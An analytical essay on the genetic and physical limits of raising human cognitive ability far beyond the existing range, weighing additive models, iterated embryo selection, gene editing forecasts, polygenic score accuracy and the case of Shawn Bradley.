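This reply weakens the account less than it first appears to. By the formula above, mutation could keep a harmful variant at 1 percent only if each copy reduced a person's surviving offspring by less than one part in a million. But in a breeding population of 10,000, chance overwhelms any selection weaker than about 1 in 20,000. Variants that are common today must therefore have become common for some reason other than a balance between mutation and selection, so their lack of skew doesn't show whether *rare* variants are mostly harmful.

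The missing skew is better evidence about how strongly selection favoured ability. A typical common variant might shift ability by 0.01 SD. If each extra SD had raised the number of surviving children by 5 percent, that variant would have had an advantage of 1 in 2,000, ten times the level below which chance outweighs selection. Tens of thousands of years of such selection should have left the ability-lowering versions noticeably rarer. So selection was probably weaker or less steady than that, or the variants had other effects that cancelled the advantage, or an intermediate level of ability was best for reproduction. An intermediate optimum would produce no skew, because selection then works against the rarer version of a variant whether it raises or lowers ability.

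The most favorable possibility for enhancement is that the genetic differences between people are damage, because replacing a broken variant with a working one has no obvious hidden drawback. Suppose that people carry an average of 1,000 slightly harmful variants, inherited independently. The number would then vary with an SD of only about 32, so the luckiest of eight billion people would still have around 800. The limit on this kind of repair would therefore lie far beyond +6 SD and beyond any genome that has ever existed. If the variants instead persist because of trade-offs, the drawbacks begin near the average and accumulate with each change. If they are common only by chance, evolution gives no particular reason to expect a drawback from changing any of them.

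The likely explanation is damage for the rare variants and some combination of chance and trade-offs for the common ones. This makes the common variants less certain tools for enhancement, although researchers can measure them best.

### Physical limits on a larger brain

Evolutionary arguments concern which traits would have spread in the past, whereas physical limits would also constrain an engineer trying to improve the brain. Bostrom and colleagues report that the brain makes up 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy, or about 60 percent in newborns. They put the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability at about 0.4.

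If that correlation were entirely causal, each extra SD of brain size would add 0.4 SD of ability, so an average person would need a brain 17.5 SDs larger than average to reach +7 SD through size alone. With a mean volume of about 1,300 cubic centimetres and an SD of about 120, that brain would be 3,400 cubic centimetres, or 2.6 times the normal size. A weaker correlation would require an even larger brain. The table shows some of the consequences if everything kept its present proportions.

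| Quantity | Average brain | Brain 2.6 times as large | Do modern conditions help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power use | 20 watts | 52 watts | Yes, with about 660 extra kilocalories a day |
| Head circumference at birth | 35 cm | 48 cm | Partly, through caesarean birth or more growth after birth |
| Time for a signal to travel from front to back at 5 metres per second | 34 milliseconds | 47 milliseconds | No |

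Energy is the easiest of these limits to relax. Needing an extra 660 kilocalories a day could have killed a forager in a bad season, but in a rich country it means one more meal. The birth canal is a harder problem. Walking upright limits the width of the pelvis, and a newborn's head already fits through with difficulty. A newborn with a head circumference of 48 cm, which is typical of a toddler, would be unusually difficult to deliver even by caesarean. Slower growth in the womb and longer growth afterwards would avoid this. Infants would be helpless for longer, but that is far less dangerous now than it was in prehistory.

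A bigger brain needs longer axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons, and better food and obstetrics don't change that. In fibres with myelin, a fatty insulation, signal speed is roughly proportional to thickness. For signals to still travel from the front of the brain to the back in 34 milliseconds, fibres that are 38 percent longer would also have to be 38 percent thicker, so each would take up 2.6 times its present volume. If the number of long fibres also grew 2.6 times, together they would fill almost seven times as much space. Long fibres already account for much of the white matter, which makes up nearly half the brain, so the brain would have to be larger than 3,400 cubic centimetres, which would make the fibres longer still. Fibres without myelin would have to thicken even more, because their speed grows only with the square root of thickness.

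Designers could save space by connecting distant regions less densely, as larger mammalian brains tend to do, but the regions would then share less information. They could also make the axons thinner, but this slows signals and eventually makes them unreliable. An axon fires when channels in its membrane open, and heat opens some channels at random. Halving an axon's thickness makes the voltage change from one stray channel about 2.8 times larger, and below roughly 0.1 micrometres, a single channel can set off a false signal. The thinnest axons in the human cortex are already close to that size, so they can't shrink much further.

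However, limits on brain size do not necessarily limit ability. A sperm whale's brain weighs about 8 kilograms, so living tissue can grow and run a brain several times larger than ours, although nobody knows how well the human design would work at that scale. Not every route to +7 SD would need a giant brain, either. If a +7 SD person differed from today's able people only in degree, the same correlation of 0.4 would imply a brain 2.8 SDs larger than average, or about 1,640 cubic centimetres. Around one living person in 390 has a brain at least that large.

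## What genetic models predict beyond the range

Nobody has observed a brain at +7 SD, so the case that one is possible rests largely on genetic models. These models take the small effects that genetic variants have among living people and calculate what would happen if one person had far more of the favourable variants. In the simplest model, the existing human range covers only a small part of what today's variants allow.

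### The additive ceiling

Suppose *n* places in the genome affect ability. Each has two equally common versions, and each copy of the favourable version adds the same small amount to ability. A person inherits one copy of each place from each parent, and so can carry from 0 to 2*n* favourable copies.

Counting them is like counting heads in 2*n* tosses of a fair coin. The average is *n* and the SD is √(*n*/2). The best possible genotype has two favourable copies everywhere, which is *n* more than average, so its distance above the mean in genetic SDs is

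$$\frac{n}{\sqrt{n/2}}=\sqrt{2n}$$

This is about 45 for 1,000 variants and 141 for 10,000.

A genetic SD is smaller than an SD of IQ, because the environment also makes people differ. If additive effects account for half the variance in IQ, one genetic SD is 15 × √0.5, or 10.6 points. Reaching +7 SD in IQ (105 points) through genes alone then takes 9.9 genetic SDs. With 10,000 variants, that means having about 10,700 favourable copies out of a possible 20,000, which is 700 more than the average person has. In the coin comparison, this is 53.5 percent heads. In this model, +7 SD is impossible only if fewer than 49 variants affect ability.

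These figures illustrate the model and are not forecasts, and real variants differ from the model in ways that move the ceiling. Unequal effects lower it, because a few large variants increase the spread between people more than they increase the maximum. If most effects are small and a few are large, in the pattern that statisticians call exponential, the ceiling for 10,000 variants falls from 141 to 100. Frequency matters too. If the favourable version of every variant has frequency *f*, the ceiling is

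$$\sqrt{\frac{2n(1-f)}{f}}$$

With 10,000 variants, there is room for 47 SDs of improvement if nine in ten copies are already favourable, and 424 SDs if only one in ten is. Both ceilings are far above +7 SD.

### Hsu's hundred standard deviations

The physicist Stephen Hsu made this reasoning well known in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014). He estimated that about 10,000 variants affect ability and used √*n* as a rough size for one SD, so each SD takes 100 extra favourable variants and there is room for about 100 SDs. He placed John von Neumann at perhaps +6 SD and argued that genotypes exist that would be as far beyond von Neumann as von Neumann was beyond an ordinary person, at about +12 SD. In a popular article for Nautilus, *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming*, he put the maximum IQ at more than 1,000 but doubted that IQ scores mean anything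 at that level.

Hsu's estimate of 10,000 variants rests on weak evidence. He compared the genomes of several thousand people in pairs and found about 40 more differences between two people for each SD that separated them in ability. But random variation between pairs was about 1,500 differences, and averaging reduced this noise only to between 50 and 100, which is still larger than the effect. He treats the result mainly as evidence that the number of variants is not much above 10,000. Even if his estimate is ten times too high, the ceiling would fall only by a factor of about three, because it depends on the square root of the number of variants.

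The figure of 100 SDs also ignores how common the favourable versions are, as Hsu says. In a toy example in the same notes, the average person has 1,000 harmful variants and each SD of ability corresponds to about 33 of them, so removing them all would add 30 SDs, not 100.

A more serious doubt is whether effects measured one variant at a time still add up when one person has thousands of favourable variants. In *SRG 4*, an online reading group's discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one participant objected that a gene variant's effect depends on which variants of other genes are present. Others answered that additive effects account for most of the heritable variation, and that large datasets can reveal the interactions.

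The answer is right about differences between living people. Relatives resemble each other in ability roughly in proportion to the share of genes they have in common, as an additive model predicts. Hsu also proposes finding interactions by first identifying the variants that matter and then testing only combinations of those. In one of his simulations, genetic differences accounted for 70 percent of the variance, including 25 points from interactions. His method left only about 10 points unexplained.

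But Hsu also explains why strong interactions can contribute little to the variation between people. If a variant has a frequency of 1 percent, about 2 percent of people have one copy and only one person in 10,000 has two. Combinations of rare variants are rarer still, so they hardly affect statistics for the whole population, even if they strongly affect the few people who have them. A designed genome could contain many such combinations. About 80 living people should have two copies of each of two such variants, but probably no one has ever had two copies of each of three, so researchers can't learn what that combination does from data on living people, however much they collect.

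This matters less if the rare versions are the harmful ones, as Hsu believes they mostly are. The best genome would then have the common version everywhere, and the common versions of any two variants already occur together in most people. *SRG 4* calls removing rare mutations "spell-checking". The risk is greater for a genome that combines rare favourable variants.

+7 SD could be possible even if the estimated ceiling is too high by a large factor. The ceiling in Hsu's example assumes that effects stay additive over all 30 SDs, but a person at +7 SD would lack only about 230 of the usual 1,000 harmful variants. Hsu also notes that breeders have moved chickens and maize many SDs from their ancestors. The additive model is therefore fairly good evidence that people don't run out of useful variants at +6 SD, but poor evidence about what a brain near the ceiling would be like.

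### Copying one genome or recombining many

Cloning, the fullest use of an exemplar as a template, would avoid the problem of interactions because every combination in the new genome would have already worked in a living person. A laboratory would replace an embryo's DNA with DNA from a donor's body cell, producing in effect an identical twin born years later.

Cloning can't produce a better genome than the donor's, and the clone will usually be less able than the donor. People with extreme scores tend to have had good luck as well as good genes, and the clone gets only the genes. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that a clone of the best available donor would average 3 to 4 SDs above the mean. If the donor is at +6 SD and heritability is 0.6, clones average +3.6 SD, and about one in 740 scores as high as the donor. Making more clones would produce a few lucky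 ones without raising the average.

Recombination, the shuffling of parental genes in ordinary reproduction, can go further, because a child may inherit favourable variants from each parent that the other lacks. In the additive model, the children of two parents at +3 genetic SDs average +3, with an SD of about 0.7. Half of them therefore exceed both parents genetically, and the best of ten embryos averages +4.1. Recombination also breaks up gene combinations that worked in the parents, so predictions about a child, unlike predictions about a clone, depend on the additive model.

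### Iterated embryo selection

One round of recombination and selection adds about one genetic SD. Animal breeders repeat the process over many generations, but a human generation takes about 25 years. Carl Shulman proposed a way around this in 2009, according to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, set out the procedure in four steps:

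1. Read the genomes of a number of embryos and select those with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from the selected embryos and turn them into sperm and eggs, in six months or less.
3. Combine the new sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until large genetic changes have accumulated.

Only the final embryos would go into a womb. Ten generations, at six months each, would take five years. The main obstacle, according to the EA Forum, is making sperm and eggs from embryonic stem cells.

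Shulman and Bostrom projected how many IQ points selection could add over a randomly chosen embryo:

| Selection | Projected gain in IQ points | Flagged for diminishing returns? |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 embryos | 4.2 | No |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 | No |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 | No |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 | No |
| Five generations of best of 10 | Less than 65 | Yes |
| Ten generations of best of 10 | Less than 130 | Yes |
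| Cumulative limit, with additive variants optimised for cognition | More than 100, but less than 300 | Yes, for the upper figure |

The single-round figures assume that predicted IQ has an SD of 7.5 points among embryos from the same parents. A perfect predictor would find that spread if additive genetic effects accounted for half the variance in IQ, because the genetic SD would then be 10.6 points in the population and about 0.7 times that among siblings. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, puts the spread of IQ among siblings at 7 to 11 points and calls 7.5 conservative. Existing predictors are far from perfect, so real gains would be smaller.

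A single round would take the child of average parents no further than +1.6 SD. Five generations would take that child to somewhere below +4.3 SD, which is still inside the human range, and ten to somewhere below +8.7 SD. The process would therefore pass the top of the range only in the later generations, unless the donors were unusually able to begin with. Even the highest figure in the table, 300 points, is less than a third of the gain that Hsu imagined.

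The repeated rounds become less productive partly because genetic variation shrinks, more through chance than through selection using up good variants. If ten embryos supply the sperm and eggs for each round, roughly 5 percent of the remaining variation disappears each time because some variants fail to be passed on. Ten rounds then yield about as much as nine would without the loss. Using only two or three embryos per round would lose variation much faster. Selection itself has little effect when many variants are involved. If 10,000 variants start at a frequency of one half, reaching +7 SD raises the average frequency of the favourable version only to 53.5 percent, which leaves nearly all the variation in place.

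Small numbers of parents also cause inbreeding, which gives children two copies of the same harmful variant. Shulman and Bostrom recommend starting with many donors or using some of the selection to remove harmful recessive variants. But more donors make the children less closely related to the people who raise them, and selecting against disease leaves less selection for ability. Branwen notes that crossing the finished embryo with the intended parents would make the child more closely related to them but undo most of the gain.

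Iterated selection would have two problems because nobody grows up between rounds. First, polygenic scores mostly use markers that lie near the causal variants, and each round of recombination separates some markers from their variants. Branwen considers this unimportant for ordinary embryo selection because researchers will have retrained the scores on new people long before it matters, but iterated selection would produce no new people between rounds to retrain them on. Second, breeders have always been able to check their results by looking at the animals, but the laboratory would have no adults to look at. If some combination of variants stopped helping at +4 SD, the laboratory would keep selecting for it and find out only from the children born at the end.

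### Editing many variants at once

Editing would skip the rounds of breeding and change the chosen variants directly. The model that Visscher and colleagues use for this is the additive one with realistic frequencies. If variant *i* raises a trait by *β* per copy and has frequency *p*, then making everyone's two copies the trait-raising version increases the average by

$$\Delta=\sum_i 2(1-p_i)\beta_i$$

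If all frequencies are one half and all effects are equal, this reduces to the *n* extra copies in the coin example. For a disease, they assume that everyone has a hidden liability, that liability follows a bell curve across the population, and that people above some threshold become ill. Editing lowers the liability. The table gives their projections for up to ten edits per disease, with the change in liability that each projection implies.

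| Disease | Lifetime risk without editing | Risk after ten edits | Implied fall in liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | 10% | 0.2% | 1.6 SD |
| Coronary artery disease | 6% | 0.1% | 1.5 SD |
| Alzheimer's disease | 5% | Under 0.6% | At least 0.9 SD |
| Schizophrenia | 1% | 0.1% | 0.8 SD |
| Major depression | 15% | 9% | 0.3 SD |

These large falls in risk come from modest changes in liability. About one person in 18 already has a liability for diabetes at least 1.6 SDs below the average. By contrast, five edits would lower LDL cholesterol, the kind that contributes to heart disease, by about five SDs, because some rare variants have large protective effects.

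Geneticists know of no comparable variants for ability. Branwen puts the typical effect at 0.2 IQ points, so reaching +7 SD would take about 525 successful edits, similar to the 700 copies in the additive example. The edits would also have to change the variants that affect the brain. A marker that lies near one of these variants is good enough for selecting embryos, but editing it does nothing. Branwen estimated that as few as one in ten of the markers in a score might be causal and that about five edits were safe, for a total gain of 0.1 IQ points. The forecast by Visscher and colleagues is more optimistic because it covers edits to tens or hundreds of causal variants.

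They also write that polygenic editing could move human traits, conceivably including intelligence and height, many SDs from the current average, to levels nobody has ever had. They add that their predictions are less reliable for such changes. Harmful interactions between rare protective variants may have gone unnoticed because so few people have both. Evolution tends to keep variants with large effects rare, which suggests that large changes are harmful on average. An embryo edited for an extreme change might not survive.

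The model represents interactions by multiplying the expected change by the genetic correlation between edited and unedited genomes, a number between 0 and 1. If that correlation is 0.5, the liability for diabetes falls by 0.8 SDs instead of 1.6, and the risk falls from 10 percent to about 2 percent instead of 0.2 percent. This adjustment covers only a mild kind of error, in which each edit achieves less than expected but more edits always do more good. The model therefore cannot represent a trait that gets worse when edits push it too far.

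They discuss a safeguard that would allow only combinations of variants that already occur naturally. They calculate that one person in two billion has all ten of the protective variants against Alzheimer's disease, so about four living people might. This rule would permit a great deal of disease prevention but rule out a genome assembled to exceed every living person.

### Whether good changes can go too far

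Further editing might make a trait worse if variants act by moving some hidden setting towards its best value. The setting could be how easily connections between neurons strengthen, or how long the brain stays adaptable in childhood. If most people are below the best value, any variant that raises the setting helps nearly everyone who has it, and geneticists will measure a steady positive effect. But someone who has all of these variants may end up far past the best value.

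An invented example shows how little warning there might be. Let *x* be the setting, measured in SDs from the average, and let performance be

$$x-0.1x^2$$

The straight part, *x*, has a variance of 1 and the curved part, 0.1*x*², has a variance of only 0.02, so the curve accounts for about 2 percent of the variation between people. Yet performance peaks at *x* = 5. Someone at *x* = 7 performs the same as someone at *x* = 3, and someone at *x* = 10 scores zero, the same as a person with an average setting.

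Even that 2 percent might not show up in IQ scores. Up to *x* = 5, people with a higher setting always perform better, so their ranking on the test matches their ranking on the setting. In this simple case, fitting the scores to the bell curve would make the relationship a perfectly straight line up to +5 SD. The bend would be more likely to show up in measures with natural units, such as reaction time.

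The danger is much smaller if ability depends on many settings at once. Suppose that it is the sum of *m* independent settings, rescaled so that its SD is 1. Spreading the change evenly, a person reaches +7 SD when each setting moves by

$$\frac{7}{\sqrt{m}}$$

If every setting has the same curve as before, the loss from curvature is about 4.9/√*m*, which gives these results:

| Number of settings | Change in each | Share of people already that high on one given setting | Performance actually reached |
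|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 SD | 1 in 800 billion | 2.1 |
| 4 | 3.5 SD | 1 in 4,300 | 4.6 |
| 25 | 1.4 SD | 1 in 12 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 0.7 SD | 1 in 4 | 6.5 |

With one setting, the enhanced person needs a value that nobody has ever had. With a hundred, about a quarter of the population exceeds each value needed, so doctors can study billions of people to see whether it does any harm. They can't study anyone with the whole combination, because the chance that one person is that high on all hundred is less than 1 in 10⁶¹.

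With the same hundred settings, moving a genome 100 SDs, close to Hsu's ceiling, would shift each setting by 10. The curve has fallen back to zero at that point, so a person with nearly every favourable variant would perform no better than average. In this example, +7 SD is well within reach, but performance peaks at about half of Hsu's distance, and any further shift is wasted or harmful.

How well the reply works depends on how many different features of the brain the variants affect, which we can't infer from the number of variants. Ten thousand variants could act on a thousand different features, or they could all make tiny changes to the same one. An additive model would fit both cases equally well within the human range.

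It also depends on the settings being independent in their drawbacks as well as their benefits. Suppose that each of the hundred settings slightly increases the brain's energy use. If those increases account for all the differences in energy use between people, a shift of 0.7 SD in every setting raises total energy use by 7 SDs, even though no single setting looks unusual. Spreading an enhancement over many parts of the brain keeps each part from being pushed too far, but it can still overload what the parts share, such as blood supply, skull space or the capacity to shed heat.

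Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who advocates germline engineering, draws a related distinction between variants that make the brain bigger and variants that change how it divides its resources. Adding neurons might improve many abilities at once, up to the physical limits on brain size. Changing how a brain of fixed size divides its resources can help only until it reaches the best division.

Suppose that a share *s* of the brain's resources goes to abstract reasoning and the rest to everything else, and that useful thinking is proportional to √(*s*(1 − *s*)), since good reasoning is of little use without perception and memory. If *s* is now 0.3 and each of twenty variants raises it by 0.02, the first ten together improve thinking by 9 percent and the next ten cancel the improvement. Yet each of the twenty looks beneficial when tested alone in an ordinary person. A polygenic score trained on ordinary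 people would therefore give all twenty positive weights, as it would variants that enlarge the brain.

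## What human genome data say about the top of the range

The genetic models assume that variants which raise ability among ordinary people will keep raising it in someone who has far more of them. Genome data can test this assumption only within the range of people available to study.

### How much the scores predict now

A polygenic score's usefulness depends on its correlation with ability. The square of that correlation is the share of the variance in ability that the score explains, which until recently was around 10 percent at best. In *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’*, Lin and Plomin (2025) followed 10,000 white British children and found that a score combining genetic data on ability and education explained 12 percent of the variance by early adulthood. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) reports 16.4 percent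 for a 13-question reasoning test in the UK Biobank.

Both figures come from comparing people in different families, which makes the scores look more powerful than they are. If a variant happens to be more common in families that own many books, and books raise test results, the variant will correlate with higher results even if it does nothing in the brain. Siblings grow up with the same books and inherit their parents' variants at random, so a correlation that holds between siblings is much better evidence that genes are the cause. A selected or edited embryo will grow up in the same home whatever its genome, so parents can expect a gain only from the part of the correlation that remains between siblings. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* defends the larger figure for most purposes but accepts that the sibling figure is the relevant one for embryo selection.

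Estimates differ on how much of the correlation remains when siblings are compared with each other. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs*, a British study of fraternal twins, found that about half remained. The 2026 paper, which compared 4,642 pairs of siblings in the Biobank, found that 88 percent remained.

| Trait and sample | Correlation among unrelated people | Correlation between siblings |
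|---|---|---|
| General ability, British twins at about 25 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Reasoning test, UK Biobank | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| The same test, corrected for noise | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| General ability, American children aged 9 and 10 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Adult height, British twins | 0.61 | 0.53 |

The Biobank estimate is more precise because it uses over four times as many pairs. But the researchers who produced it have a company that sells the score, and the journal let them keep the algorithm secret, so outsiders can't verify the 16.4 percent. One of the three reviewers recommended rejecting the paper unless the researchers disclosed the algorithm. The researchers also built a second score from public data, which they report supports the same conclusions.

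The correction for noise is reasonable in principle. The Biobank test takes a few minutes and has a reliability of only 0.61, so a polygenic score correlates less strongly with the test than with the ability behind it. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.36 by the square root of the reliability gives 0.46. Combining the Biobank results with those from the American children gives about 0.45.

If 0.45 is right, reaching +7 SD by raising the score alone would take a score 15.6 SDs above average. The highest score among everyone alive is probably about +6.4 SD, and people with that score would have an average IQ of around 150.

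### Whether prediction bends at the top

Researchers can look for diminishing returns by dividing people into ten equal groups by score and plotting each group's average ability. If every step up in score brings the same gain, the points will lie on a straight line. The British twin researchers drew such plots and also tested for a curve directly by adding the square of the score to their equations. They found no sign of a curve in any cognitive or educational trait.

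That result covers only a small part of the distance. The top tenth of people have an average score of +1.75 SD, and a bend that would ruin an attempt at +7 SD could be almost invisible there. Suppose that ability, in SDs, depends on the score *x* like this:

$$0.30x-0.02x^2$$

Ability would then peak at a score of +7.5 SD, and further increases in the score would lower ability. At the peak, ability would have risen by 17 IQ points instead of the 34 that a straight line predicts. Yet the curved part would account for less than 0.1 percent of the variance. With about 2,200 unrelated people, the twin study had roughly a one-in-four chance of detecting it. Researchers could detect it easily with a sample of 100,000, which existing biobanks could provide.

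Another approach is to study the genomes of people already near the top. *Thinking positively* (Shakeshaft, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2015) used data from three million Swedish conscripts, including 360,000 pairs of brothers and 9,000 pairs of twins. If high ability had special causes, such as a rare mutation or a lucky combination of interacting genes, the brothers of very able men should resemble them less than the rest of the distribution would suggest. But according to the review *Genetics and intelligence differences*, ability was as heritable in the top 4 percent as in the rest of the distribution.

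*A genome-wide association study for extremely high intelligence* (2018) looked further up the range, comparing 1,238 people from the top 3 in 10,000 with 8,172 ordinary people. The paper puts the first group's average IQ at about 170, although on the bell curve the top 3 in 10,000 average about 156. The genetic correlation between belonging to this group and IQ in the general population was 0.86, where 1 would mean that the same variants matter in the same proportions. Three variants in one gene seemed to distinguish the high-IQ group, but studies of normal-range IQ did not find this link.

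Rare variants could still matter more at the top than common ones. In *A genome-wide analysis of putative functional and exonic variation*, Spain, Pedroso and colleagues (2015) searched the protein-coding parts of the genome and found no single protein-altering variant reliably associated with extremely high intelligence. Among the variants with weak statistical links to it, the highly intelligent group had fewer rare versions than chance would predict. This fits the view that rare variants are mostly harmful, and it suggests that very able people have more of the common helpful variants and fewer harmful ones. The result doesn't show whether each helpful variant adds as much at +4 SD as at the average.

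Many other traits look different at their extremes. *Distinct genetic architecture in the tails of complex traits* (Souaiaia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 74 traits in the UK Biobank, including blood chemistry, body measurements and some cognitive measures. It tested how high people with extreme traits score for common variants. If one rare variant with a large effect made someone extreme, their score should be closer to average than a straight line predicting scores from trait values would suggest.

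In 68 of the 74 traits, the genetic scores of people in the top or bottom 1 percent departed from the linear trend. Of the 108 tails that departed, 98 had scores closer to average than the trend predicted. The gap averaged 0.18 SD in the most extreme 0.5 percent of people and 0.33 SD in the most extreme 0.1 percent. Adding known rare variants to the scores removed about half of the gap in the 11 traits where the improvement was clear.

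This may be less of a problem for ability than for other traits. *Striking Departures from Polygenic Architecture in the Tails of Complex Traits* (Souaiaia, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the analysis, found the clearest departure among the questionnaire and cognitive traits in age at menopause, not in a mental test. For traits where people with higher values have more children, the shortfall was mostly in the *lower* tail. Ability might follow that pattern if selection favoured it in the past, although people with higher ability tend to have fewer children today.

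A shortfall also doesn't imply that raising the score would stop working. Some very tall people have ordinary height scores because a rare variant made them tall, but a person with an extraordinary score could still be as tall as the score predicts. The ten tails that departed in the other direction are more worrying for enhancement, because people with extreme traits had more of the relevant common variants than expected. This could mean that each additional variant added less. Souaiaia and colleagues suggest interactions between genes, or between genes and environments, as possible causes.

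Before any of this analysis, the researchers removed everyone 6 standard deviations or more from the average on a trait. This is a sensible precaution against faulty measurements, but it also removes the people whose data would tell us most about the end of the human range.

### Height, and one very tall man

Height is a better test of the additive model than cognitive ability because its measurement has no ceiling and genetic scores predict it better. *Identification and analysis of individuals who deviate from their genetically-predicted phenotype* describes a score that explained 32 percent of the variance in height among 158,951 people. Each additional SD of score was associated with an extra 0.56 SD of height. Some people are also far more extreme in height than anyone is known to be in ability, and one of them has let geneticists study his genome.

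Shawn Bradley, a retired American basketball player, is 2.29 metres tall and has no known medical condition that would explain it. In *Common DNA Variants Accurately Rank an Individual of Extreme Height*, Sexton, Ebbert and colleagues (2018) put him 8.6 SDs above the average American man. They used an SD of 6.05 centimetres. An SD nearer 7.5 centimetres would put him about 7 SDs above average, the figure that advocates of enhancement quote. If height followed a bell curve, someone that far above average by either estimate should be too rare to exist, so the curve is evidently a poor guide to the far tail of height. It may be equally poor for ability.

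The researchers scored Bradley on 2,910 genetic markers and compared him with 1,020 other people of northern European descent. His score was the highest by a wide margin, at 4.2 SDs above the average. BYU News, in *BYU genetic researchers solve giant mystery*, reported that he had nearly every common variant that increases height and had reached his full genetic potential. The paper's own counts contradict the first claim. Bradley has the taller version in about 56 percent of the copies, compared with just over 50 percent for the average person in the comparison group. He is enormously tall with only a slight excess of favourable variants, as the coin-tossing model predicts, and about 44 percent of his copies are still the shorter version.

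It is much less clear how much of his height those variants explain. Sexton and colleagues report that his score predicts only 10 millimetres of extra height, although he is 52 centimetres taller than average. They attribute the gap to environment, interactions and other missing factors, but a mistake in the units probably explains much of it. The scores they report have an SD of 2.2 millimetres, but a score that explained 14 percent of the variance in height, as an earlier one with 697 markers did, would need an SD of about 23 millimetres. Their score also failed to predict height among 407 members of the comparison group (correlation 0.06).

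A more predictive score would still leave most of his height unexplained. If each SD of score corresponds to 0.56 SD of height, a score of +4.2 SD predicts a height of +2.4 SD, or about 1.91 metres if an SD is 6.05 centimetres. The rest must come from variants that the score missed, from his environment or from chance.

Bradley's case is also limited evidence because the researchers chose him for being extremely tall and healthy, which made a high score likely. A test of enhancement would instead select people with extremely high scores and then measure their height. About one person in 75,000 has a score of +4.2 SD or higher, which makes roughly 2,000 American men, and nearly all of them must be far shorter than Bradley. Many of the tallest people have pituitary disorders, and one man chosen partly for his health can't show how often a genome built for great height would cause illness.

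He does show that a healthy person can be 7 SD above the mean in one trait and that common genetic variants contribute to this. There is no equivalent person for cognitive ability.

### The forecasts in "How to Make Superbabies"

*How to Make Superbabies*, an online essay from 2025, is the most detailed attempt to calculate how much gene editing could raise ability. It ranks variants by their estimated effects, allows for the difficulty of identifying the causal ones, and projects the gain from editing them in one embryo. The essay first estimated that 500 edits would add about 50 IQ points, then revised the figure to about 85 after correcting two mistakes.

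A child who would otherwise have had an IQ of 100 would reach +3.3 SD under the first estimate and +5.7 SD under the second. About 60 living people should exceed +5.7 SD, so neither estimate goes beyond the existing human range. At the more optimistic rate of 0.17 points per edit, +7 SD would take more than 600 edits, and probably many more because the plan uses the most effective variants first. No one can yet safely make even a small fraction of that many edits in an embryo.

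Critics objected to several steps. One reader pointed out that the authors had corrected too much for noise in the Biobank test, multiplying by 1.5 instead of its square root, 1.22. They had also left out the reduction needed to go from unrelated people to siblings. The two errors made the gain about 50 percent too large. The authors accepted both points but expected a more powerful predictor to roughly cancel out the errors, though they admitted that nobody could properly evaluate it because it was unpublished.

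The size of the sibling correction is still uncertain. An estimated gain of 85 points depends on the assumption that 18 percent of the apparent effect disappears when siblings are compared, which is close to the Biobank result. If half of it disappears, as in the twin study, the gain falls to about 52 points.

A longer critique argued that many of the variants in such a plan are only markers that lie near causal ones. Statistical methods called fine-mapping estimate which of several neighbouring variants is responsible. The reply was that these methods determine only how efficient editing is, not whether it works. That is fair, but the forecast is about efficiency. The critic suspected that more than half of the variants would do nothing when edited. If so, and if the forecast had not already allowed for this, the gain would fall by more than half.

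The same critic thought that the effects were too large even for the causal variants. When researchers estimate thousands of small effects and choose the largest, they tend to choose variants whose estimates were inflated by luck. The usual remedy is to shrink each estimate. If real effects have a spread of *τ* and the errors have a spread of *σ*, the best guess is

$$\text{estimated effect}\times\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

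When the two spreads are equal, this halves every estimate. The software used to make the estimates shrank them within each stretch of DNA, as the critic later acknowledged, but he argued that it should also have shrunk them across the whole genome. The omission matters more for 500 edits than for five, because the later edits rely on weaker evidence.

His most general objection, which would hold even if every effect were correct, was that a model can fit the data very well and still be badly wrong at an IQ of 185, because about 95 percent of people have IQs between 70 and 130. The authors conceded that tests could probably confirm results only up to an IQ of 150 to 170. They offered Bradley as an example of additive effects continuing to an extreme, but agreed that his case wasn't enough evidence. They planned to check whether scores stay accurate at different levels and to look for evidence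 in livestock.

The authors consulted only one statistical geneticist before publishing and later said they should have consulted several. Their estimate rose by 70 percent when they rechecked it, so it is too unstable to rely on. The essay makes a reasonable case that editing enough causal variants would raise ability substantially, but it doesn't establish whether 500 edits would add 30 points or 85.

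### What embryo testing can do today

The only practical way to use these scores to raise ability is to choose between embryos during fertility treatment. According to Aporia's *A new polygenic score for intelligence*, the 16.4 percent figure comes from Herasight, a start-up that offers embryo selection. Herasight's main scientific claim is that its score predicts differences between siblings nearly as well as differences between strangers.

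The blog post *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* argues that selection has limited value for continuous traits such as height or ability. The calculation needs only the genetic variation between siblings and the accuracy of the score within families. Siblings' scores vary about 0.71 times as much as those of the whole population. The best of ten embryos averages 1.54 SDs above the batch mean on that narrower scale, so with a sibling correlation of 0.45 the expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo is

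$$15\times1.54\times0.71\times0.45\approx7\text{ points}$$

| Number of embryos | Gain if the sibling correlation is 0.15 | Gain if it is 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 points | 2.7 points |
| 5 | 1.9 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 7.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.2 | 15.5 |

All these figures assume that every embryo could lead to a healthy birth. The review *Embryo selection* estimated in 2016 that choosing among ten embryos could add about 3 points with the best score then available, and about 9 with a perfect score for common variants. If Herasight's results hold up, most of that improvement has already happened.

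Seven points is an average, and individual results would vary widely. If the standard deviation among siblings is 11 points, the chosen child would be more able than an unselected brother or sister only about two times in three. The average gain would probably be smaller for families without European ancestry. In the company's own data, the score kept about 66 percent of its predictive strength among African Americans and 59 percent among East Asian Americans, although the East Asian American sample had only 136 people.

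*The Genetics of Intelligence* (Reis and Spinath, 2025) describes polygenic scores as "primarily of scientific interest" for now, but increasingly informative about individuals.

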